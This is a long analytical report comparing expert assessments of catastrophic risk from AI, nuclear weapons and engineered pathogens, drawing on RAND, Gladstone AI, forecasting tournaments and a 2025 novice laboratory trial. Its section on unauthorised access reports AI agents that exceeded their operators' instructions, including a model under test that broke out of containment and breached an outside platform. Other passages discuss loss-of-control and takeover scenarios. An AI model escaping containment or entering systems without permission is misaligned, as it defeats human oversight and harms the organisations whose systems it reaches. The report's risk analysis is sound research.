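They also used a numerical threshold from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster office, under which an event is a global catastrophe if it causes more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 met that threshold, and so did COVID-19, at least in its cost.

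### What RAND quantified for nuclear war and pandemics

For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues collected other people's forecasts. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. If the yearly chance stays constant at 1 per cent, the chance of such a war by 2100 is 54 per cent, the figure in RAND's table. Over the 30 years that the Act specifies, the chance is 26 per cent, with a range of 9 to 60 per cent based on Hellman's lower and upper estimates.

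The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, obtained much lower figures. Its experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4 per cent, and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.83 per cent. These estimates come from different forecasters and also concern a different event. The institute asked about a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, while a large-scale war could kill far fewer people.

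RAND's table also seems to misstate the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The table gives 0.01 per cent, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the risk at about one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of economic value. They contradict themselves on extinction. In their summary table, they say that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could end the human species, but in their chapter on nuclear war they conclude that this is unlikely with any existing or foreseeable arsenal.

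The chapter is better to quote because it gives reasons. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, blocking sunlight, cooling the planet and damaging harvests. If 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons struck every city of at least 10 million people, the worst-case estimate is just under 165 million tonnes of soot. On a more cautious assumption about how much soot reaches the stratosphere, the estimate is less than 10 million tonnes. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs produced 750 to 2,500 million tonnes. The climate scientist Alan Robock, quoted in the chapter, thinks that civilisation would not survive a severe nuclear winter but that the human species probably would.

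The summary table gives neither a likelihood nor a death toll for pandemics. It reports strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence on the risk of pandemics from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. Pandemics with these origins are the most relevant to a comparison between AI and biological weapons.

### Why RAND gave no probability for AI

Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model of the future to use, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. They give two reasons for not centring their study on probabilities. First, there is too little evidence about several of the hazards, and they doubt that even a careful survey of experts would help with very new risks like AI. Second, the six hazards arise from such different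 processes that a table of probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". For example, an asteroid's orbit follows known laws, while the chance of nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders have yet to make.

Both reasons are sound, but the team did not apply them evenly. They argue that nobody can know the true probability of nuclear war, but they print a table of forecasts for it. For AI, they mention several surveys of researchers in a single paragraph. One of these gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and its details match those of the tournament that produced the 3.4 per cent figure for nuclear war. The team therefore had two roughly comparable figures and put them in separate chapters.

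The difference is smaller in the summary table, where estimates for nuclear war this century run from "negligible" to over 80 per cent. A planner learns little more from that range than from the words "deeply uncertain" in the AI row.

The RAND team plotted the geographic extent of each hazard's consequences against the quality of the evidence, rather than ranking the hazards. Neither axis shows likelihood, and extent is only part of severity, so a hazard's position does not show how large the risk is.

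### How AI could contribute to other catastrophes

In the AI chapter, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop argue that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. Unlike an asteroid that collides or a pathogen that infects, AI works "like pouring gas on a fire", either by helping malicious people or by failing inside systems that people depend on. The chapter applies this idea to five kinds of catastrophe.

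| Catastrophe | How AI could contribute | Judgement in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A false warning leads a commander to retaliate, or an aggressor trusts AI to find all of an enemy's missiles | Escalation through human and technical error is much likelier than a launch by AI alone |
| Pandemic | AI helps to design a pathogen or invent a cover story for acquiring one | Knowledge is not enough without equipment and laboratory work |
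| Environmental damage | Software maximises farm output and ignores the value of forests | About as likely as people causing such a catastrophe themselves, which "seems high as it is" |
| Breakdown of infrastructure and institutions | Trading software fails, or attackers corrupt the systems that guard a power grid | Depends on how fragile and connected those systems already are |
| Human disempowerment | A system far more capable than people takes control | No compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years |

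This approach helps anyone comparing AI with weapons because it connects AI to each weapon through a mechanism that specialists can examine. However, there is no estimate of how much AI adds to any of the other hazards, and because the summary table has separate rows for AI and nuclear war, readers could count the same risk twice.

The evidence on pandemics also includes an experiment on chemical weapons. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues took AI software designed to find medicines and changed its goal so that it favoured toxic molecules. In six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Chemical weapons such as nerve agents do not spread from person to person, so the result shows very little about pandemics. The example may have been placed under pandemics because chemical weapons are not among the six hazards.

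Disempowerment is the only one of the five in which AI would be more than an accelerant, and it is the one Kalra and Lathrop are most sceptical about. They consider its likelihood over a century unknowable and describe the scenarios as thought exercises. For the claim about 30 years they cite two works, one on whether AI systems could be conscious and the other on whether sudden jumps in AI performance partly result from how researchers measure it. Neither is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do in the 2050s. The chapter therefore shows that Kalra and Lathrop were unconvinced in 2024, but it is weak evidence that a takeover won't happen.

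Benjamin Boudreaux, another member of the team, compared AI with climate change instead. At a RAND event, he said that he worried less about a sudden disaster than about harms that slowly accumulate, and that AI, like climate change, might be "a slow-moving catastrophe". Nuclear war is usually seen as a sudden disaster, so his analogy leads to different priorities, such as protecting institutions over decades.

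### RAND's recommendations

Willis and colleagues recommend that governments assess these risks comprehensively, fund research into them, cooperate internationally, and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove. They also recommend making detailed plans for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it. They say there is little evidence about AI, so under their recommendations governments would, for now, research its risks before making detailed plans.

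Their options for AI include developing safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to undo changes to an AI system. They write that response and recovery planning is "not applicable" because the possible pathways are too uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with their view of AI as an amplifier. If AI helped to cause a nuclear war, survivors would need the same stocks of food and medicine that the authors recommend for any nuclear war.

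The report is also inconsistent about the trend. Its summary says that uncertainty makes it difficult to determine how the risk from AI will change over the next decade, while a table near the end says that the risk is increasing. The two statements can be reconciled if the risk is expected to rise by an unknown amount, but quoting only one could make the report sound either alarmed or undecided.

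### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

Harris and colleagues made the strongest comparison of the four, writing that advanced AI could destabilise global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons" and, in the worst case, could threaten humanity with extinction. They described two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it.

The first claim is about strategic effect, and the second is about the worst case, with no estimate of its likelihood. Neither means that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, although a reader who sees them together could easily think so.

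Another passage, quoted in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, describes AI as creating "entirely new categories of weapons of mass destruction-like and WMD-enabling catastrophic risks". A "WMD-like" risk is that AI itself does harm on the scale of such a weapon, and a "WMD-enabling" risk is that AI helps someone make or use an existing weapon. The headline of Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) dropped both qualifications and described AI as creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction, so it referred to weapons rather than risks. More than two years later, the Federation of American Scientists concluded that AI was not yet creating entirely new categories of harm. Helping someone build an existing weapon would not count as new under either description, so the quoted passage and the Federation's conclusion differ mainly on "WMD-like" risks.

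### Whose view it was

The State Department commissioned the report in the autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Gladstone was then a year-old firm that wrote such reports and briefed officials on AI safety, according to GZERO Media. It finished the report in February 2024 and published it in March. The title page states that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US Government.

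Many headlines mentioned that the government had commissioned the report, as in WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*. This is accurate, but it gives a private firm's opinion some of the authority of a government finding. The State Department asked for advice and did not adopt it as policy. Outside researchers also wrote RAND's assessment, but Congress required the government to produce an assessment, while no law required the State Department to produce this one.

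### The evidence and the proposals

VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that the authors spoke to researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials in several countries. This was a reasonable way to learn unpublished information, because AI companies keep much of what they know to themselves. However, outsiders cannot examine the interviews or see how the authors chose whom to talk to. According to GZERO Media, the authors asked people what risks kept them awake at night. If they put it that way, the answers show what worried the interviewees most, not how likely they thought it was.

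In the interviews, experts at the leading AI companies privately put the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects in 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. These estimates were informal and, according to the report, probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this hardly counts against the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 per cent chance that none would. Someone who gave 20 per cent every year, however, would expect an irreversible global incident within about five years.

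According to Claims Journal, the authors proposed that the government first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the equipment needed for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build up its own expertise. It would then create a regulatory agency with powers including licensing, and finally extend the rules to other countries. The authors call this "defense in depth", meaning that several overlapping controls protect against the failure of any one of them.

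They measured some of the trade-offs by "AI breakout timelines", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best in existence. "Breakout" comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The term only partly fits AI, because the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb is fixed, whereas the standard set by the best AI system rises every few months.

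The proposal that drew the most attention would make it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt it. His objection was political and did not address whether the danger was real. A more basic problem is that the proposals are expensive and the report gives no firm estimate of how much risk they would remove. A government that waited for such an estimate might act too late, but this would justify the cheaper interim measures more easily than a permanent limit.

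### The intelligence agencies' assessment of March 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March with the heads of four other agencies. Defense One covered it under the headline *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), but the article's first sentence calls AI "a major subtheme", which is a much weaker description. The article points to AI's use in combat and its role in economic competition, and notes that the agencies left out disinformation.

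The assessment, as quoted in Liberty Nation's *2026 annual threat assessment released*, names threats from weapons of mass destruction among the "top concerns" for the American homeland in the coming year. The others are transnational organised crime, illicit drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, and competition between major powers. AI is not on the list, so the headline does not match the agencies' stated top concerns, at least for the homeland.

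However, the list does not show that the agencies consider AI less dangerous than nuclear weapons. They introduce it with the word "including", so it may be incomplete. It also mixes threats that can't be ranked on a single measure. Illegal drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, while weapons of mass destruction have killed very few people in the United States and are a concern because of what they could do. AI might contribute to most items on the list, from organised crime to competition with China, without having its own entry.

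The order of the topics follows the administration's policy, so it is not a ranking of harm either. In the statement quoted in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment*, Gabbard said the assessment followed the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy, beginning with the homeland and moving on to global risks.

The agencies' focus on adversaries also limits what they can say about AI. A Chinese programme to build AI weapons is clearly within their remit, but an American company losing control of its own system is mainly a matter for others. The assessment is good evidence about which adversaries are using AI and for what, but it does not discuss loss of control, and that omission is not evidence that the risk is low.

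### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups by cause, and does not rank AI against weapons. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Biological and chemical misuse takes up seven pages and loss of control eight, but the order and length of the chapters do not indicate importance.

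Under this grouping, an AI-assisted pandemic counts as malicious use if a terrorist made the pathogen, and as a malfunction if an AI system released it against its operators' wishes. The grouping does not show whether biological weapons are a greater danger than AI, because the review discusses them only as something AI might help people make. The review does not assess how likely a biological attack would be without AI, and it has no chapter on nuclear weapons.

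Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's argument on biological and chemical risks. AI systems can write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, so they lower some of the barriers to making a weapon. But how much this raises the real-world risk is very uncertain, because producing a weapon is still difficult in practice. The evidence that AI lowers barriers comes from tests of what AI systems can do. Evidence about the real-world risk would have to come from people attempting the work, and few researchers have tried to collect it.

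There are no past cases of a full loss of control to study, so the International AI Safety Report instead examines whether AI systems are developing the abilities it would require. In February 2026, the report judged that current systems lacked those abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. It was written before the incidents of the following summer, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended for hours or days. Those incidents fell well short of an irreversible loss of control, but the next edition will have to consider such evidence.

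According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the review concludes overall that societies will need several layers of safeguards, stronger institutions and better ways to detect harm. It also warns that tests done before a system's release do not always predict how it will behave afterwards.

The wording had to be acceptable to a large number of experts, some of whom disagree with each other. "Substantial uncertainty" can mean that nobody has done the research, or that the experts have read the same research and drawn different conclusions. Readers often cannot tell which is meant, although a government would pay for experiments in the first case and prepare for more than one outcome in the second.

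Journalists can still create a ranking by choosing what to mention first. The opening summary of Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* mentions deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks, but not loss of control. The report itself covers all three but does not single them out as the leading dangers.

### What words can express, and how they mislead

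A written assessment can state the conditions a risk depends on, which a single cell on a risk matrix cannot show. A later RAND study examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's summary, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, AI is currently unlikely to do so on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A government could try to prevent each of these three conditions.

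An assessment in words can also separate confidence from likelihood. Willis and colleagues point out that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. A hydrologist with a century of river records and an AI researcher with only a hunch might each give a danger a 5 per cent chance. The two dangers would get the same likelihood score, but new evidence could easily change the researcher's estimate and would probably change the hydrologist's only slightly.

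The disadvantage of comparing risks in words is that words rarely indicate size. "Amplifies" would be accurate whether AI raised the chance of nuclear war by a hundredth or tripled it. People also quote short phrases without the sentences that qualified them.

| Phrase | What it claims | How people can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| AI "amplifies" nuclear war and pandemics (Willis and colleagues) | AI could make other catastrophes likelier or worse, by an unstated amount | AI is a separate danger of similar size |
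| "No compelling evidence" of a takeover within 30 years (Willis and colleagues) | The authors found no good evidence for it | The authors found good evidence against it |
| "Reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons" (Harris and colleagues) | AI could upset relations between states | AI could kill as many people as nuclear weapons |
| "A major subtheme" (Defense One) | AI comes up often in the discussion of other threats | AI is one of the top threats |
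| "Substantial uncertainty" about weapons risk (Inside Privacy) | Nobody knows how large AI's effect is | AI's effect is small |

The nuclear analogy is the most likely of these to be quoted alone, because it is vivid and readers already know what a nuclear weapon does. A fair quotation would keep the word "could", say that the comparison is about global security, and name Gladstone AI as its author. For example, a writer could say that Gladstone AI, a private firm advising the State Department, warned in 2024 that AI could destabilise relations between states as nuclear weapons did.

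## Estimating how likely and how severe each catastrophe is

To express a risk in numbers rather than words, an assessor needs to know how often a catastrophe happens and how much harm it does. For nuclear weapons, the evidence is fairly good on harm but poor on frequency. For AI, it is poor on both, although researchers have begun to run experiments on parts of the problem.

### Nuclear weapons: good physics, thin history

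Nine states hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Outside analysts can count them fairly well from official statements, past treaty declarations and satellite photographs, and they know the explosive power of most types. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and many modern warheads yield 100 kilotons or more. The area of severe blast damage grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, so a 100-kiloton warhead causes severe blast damage over about 3.5 times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did, although it is nearly seven times as powerful.

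Researchers can use such figures to calculate the deaths in a particular war. In 2019 a Princeton University team simulated an escalating war between NATO and Russia and estimated about 34 million deaths in the first few hours, not counting fallout or famine. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. The second figure is about 150 times the first, mainly because it includes the effects of soot on harvests, which nobody has been able to test.

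History is much less useful for estimating likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 tournament disagreed about how often nuclear catastrophes had happened. Most said never, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than that. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that this choice could change the final probability tenfold or more.

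Some forecasters dealt with the zero by using the "rule of three". If something has not happened in n years, and its yearly chance is constant, that chance is probably no higher than

3 / n

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For 77 years the upper limit is 3.9 per cent a year. That sounds low, but a yearly chance of 3.9 per cent from 2022 onwards would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 more than 95 per cent likely. The peaceful record since 1945 is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for this century.

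Other forecasters listed the near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and various false alarms, and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. If there were ten near misses, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was about 10 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 65 per cent. Historical records can't show which estimate is right, because none of the ten led to war, and governments may still be keeping other near misses secret.

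### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons have the longest record of use. They killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. By 2023, states had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so the number of deaths depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. This puts a rough limit on the harm from any one attack, which is probably why forecasters of global catastrophes seldom ask about chemical weapons.

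Biological weapons have no such ceiling, and the record of attacks and accidents is very short. It includes the Japanese attacks in China and a 1979 leak of anthrax spores from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an account of the tournament's biological questions, Williams writes that no biological weapon is suspected of ever having killed 100,000 people.

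The forecasters Williams describes disagreed about which past events to count. Some included only confirmed and successful attacks, while others added attempts and suspected cases. They also disagreed about whether anyone would want a biological weapon. Sceptics pointed out that an army can't aim a disease, and that bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons reach their targets more reliably. Others replied that indiscriminate killing might suit a state without nuclear weapons that wanted a deterrent, or a group that wanted to kill everyone.

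Engineered pathogens add two unknowns: how hard it is to make a virus that is both lethal and highly contagious, and whether someone who made one could use it successfully. The specialists' answers show how difficult it is to reason about this. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, more than the superforecasters' 2, yet their median forecast for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths was zero. They also gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The extra fifty years could explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimate to particular routes, or may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

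### What capability tests and company thresholds measure

For AI, the largest body of evidence comes from tests of what models can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform human experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Such tests consist mostly of short questions that experts wrote in technical language. A good score therefore shows that the information is available to someone who knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, but not that a beginner could carry out the work.

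Evidence closer to real weapons is scarce, and the reasons are unlikely to disappear soon. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and governments classify much of the relevant data, according to Security Management's summary of the International AI Safety Report. The lack of public information about AI in state weapons programmes is therefore not evidence either way about its use there. In September 2025, Chin found no credible claim that an AI model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only evidence published by then, and an attacker might need only a route that specialists already know.

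The companies that build leading models compare their test results with thresholds. Each company defines these levels of dangerous capability in advance and promises stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Chin notes that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists CBRN weapons, advanced cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour as the areas on which its members agree. The companies publish their conclusions in "system cards", documents that accompany a new model.

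The 2026 documents reach different conclusions about weapons and cyber attacks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level.

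These thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, but they do not estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. The companies also write the definitions and judge their own products, and a company may apply a level as a precaution before it has proof that the model belongs there. Levels are not equivalent across companies, so comparing OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber attacks with a biological threshold at Anthropic cannot show that one danger is greater.

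### A laboratory trial of novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

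The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measure genetic material. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant chemicals. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

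| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, full attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified before the trial began. AI access made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given how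 few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favour AI slightly. Participants with AI finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures best support a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely for these participants and models.

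The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and the beginners could not always spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used AI more did no better on the cell task than people who used it less.

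To turn the trial's result into a likelihood, an assessor also needs the number of attempts and the success rate without AI. Suppose that 100 untrained people try to make a biological weapon in the next ten years, and that one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.1. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 0.14, and multiplying by 2.62 raises it to 0.26. If AI also encouraged twice as many people to try, those results would double. The trial provides only the multiplier. The other two numbers are guesses, and they affect the answer much more.

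The trial provides even less evidence about mass casualties. The participants did not have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, set up a laboratory, produce a virus in quantity or release it, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. They were also beginners. If the FBI was right, a trained scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people are better placed to use a model's suggestions and reject its mistakes. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on its advisory board, though without authority over its design.

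### Unauthorised access in 2026

Several AI agents reached real computer systems without permission in 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentions the best-known case, in which an OpenAI model under test broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. No deaths were reported from these incidents. Because agents have now exceeded their instructions and defeated some real defences, nobody can put the likelihood of a small incident of this kind near zero, but these cases are not enough to estimate how often a small incident would become a large one. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of great earthquakes from that of small ones because they have measured how the two are related, and nobody has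 measured such a relationship for AI incidents.

### AI, nuclear war and pathogens in one tournament

No count of past events covers all these hazards, so the only way to put them on one scale at present is to ask people for probabilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the most useful attempt because it asked about AI and nuclear weapons in the same terms. Between June and October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made individual forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed anyone's mind.

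A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The following medians for 2100 come from the write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute, and from the institute's accounts of nuclear and biological risk.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
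|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the specialists' estimates were higher for AI. For extinction, both groups' estimates were highest for AI, and the superforecasters rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Which risk is greater therefore depends on whose estimates are used and how many deaths are being considered.

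Dividing a group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. For superforecasters, this is about 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear weapons. The difference comes from how the forecasters imagined the worst cases. Several teams argued that a nuclear war would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and would spare people on remote islands or in the Arctic. Some also doubted that an AI system would hunt down such people, but others thought it might use up resources that everyone needs or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

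The specialists in the table are three separate groups, each forecasting its own subject, so differences between their figures partly reflect how worried each field's recruits were. About 30 people gave the AI figures, 13 gave the nuclear figures and only 7 gave the pathogen figures. The pathogen questions came in a separate survey without any discussion, because the organisers feared that participants would spread dangerous ideas. Williams states that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, but the specialists' 1 per cent for engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55 per cent.

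One of the published nuclear figures appears to be wrong. RAND's assessment gives the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 as 0.83 per cent, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives it as 1.83 per cent.

### How the AI forecasts have fared

The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and that both superforecasters and specialists had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per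 cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent.

The specialists' accuracy about AI progress does not show that they were also right about catastrophe. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their view of the long-term risks. Knowing how fast AI will improve is also different from knowing whether it will kill people.

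The surprise still matters because many participants' views of the danger depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In a later survey, Hadshar reports, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1 per cent, and specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The survey did not repeat the question for a catastrophe short of extinction, but doubling the superforecasters' AI estimate for that would be enough to put it above their nuclear estimate. Their 2022 ranking of nuclear weapons above AI could therefore easily change, and anyone who quotes it should give the date.

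Other features of the tournament point towards lower estimates. The organisers could not wait for the answers to questions about the distant future, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Their success might show better judgement in general, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who often talk to each other, which would help them guess each other's answers. The experts were also an unusual sample. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement quotes the full report as saying that 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction.

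### Eighteen risks over ten per cent

A newer study produced much higher figures for a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey of 272 experts whose estimates a British official might use in a risk register. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned the experts in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025.

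For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. By their estimates, 18 of the risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies take no further measures. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest chance, at 21.5 per cent, followed by the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks, at 21 per cent. With practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12 per cent, but none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

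The meaning of these numbers depends on how the MIT scale defines "catastrophic". Any one of 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy would be enough. Treating 1 million deaths and $100 billion as equivalent values a life at $100,000. American government departments generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. The threshold that RAND borrowed, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, implies $1 million per death, ten times as much as the MIT scale.

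Hurricane Katrina would count as catastrophic on this scale because it cost more than $100 billion in 2005, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyber attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would also reach the threshold, even if it killed no one. If losses can accumulate over the five years, $20 billion a year is enough. The experts gave false information from AI a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Many of them probably had financial losses or harm to democracy in mind, since it is hard to see how false information would kill a million people by 2030.

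Axios opened its report by saying there was a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions in the next five years". The experts didn't give that probability. Each gave a single spread of points for each risk, covering every kind of harm together, so the chance of a million deaths can't be calculated from the published averages. The article gives the full definition further down.

Saeri and colleagues discuss many of these weaknesses. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. They acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert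 rated only the subjects they claimed to know, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The 18 figures also don't give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the risks overlap and share causes. The researchers point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two headings. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, there would be an 85 per cent chance of at least one happening, but the researchers did not estimate that chance for the actual risks.

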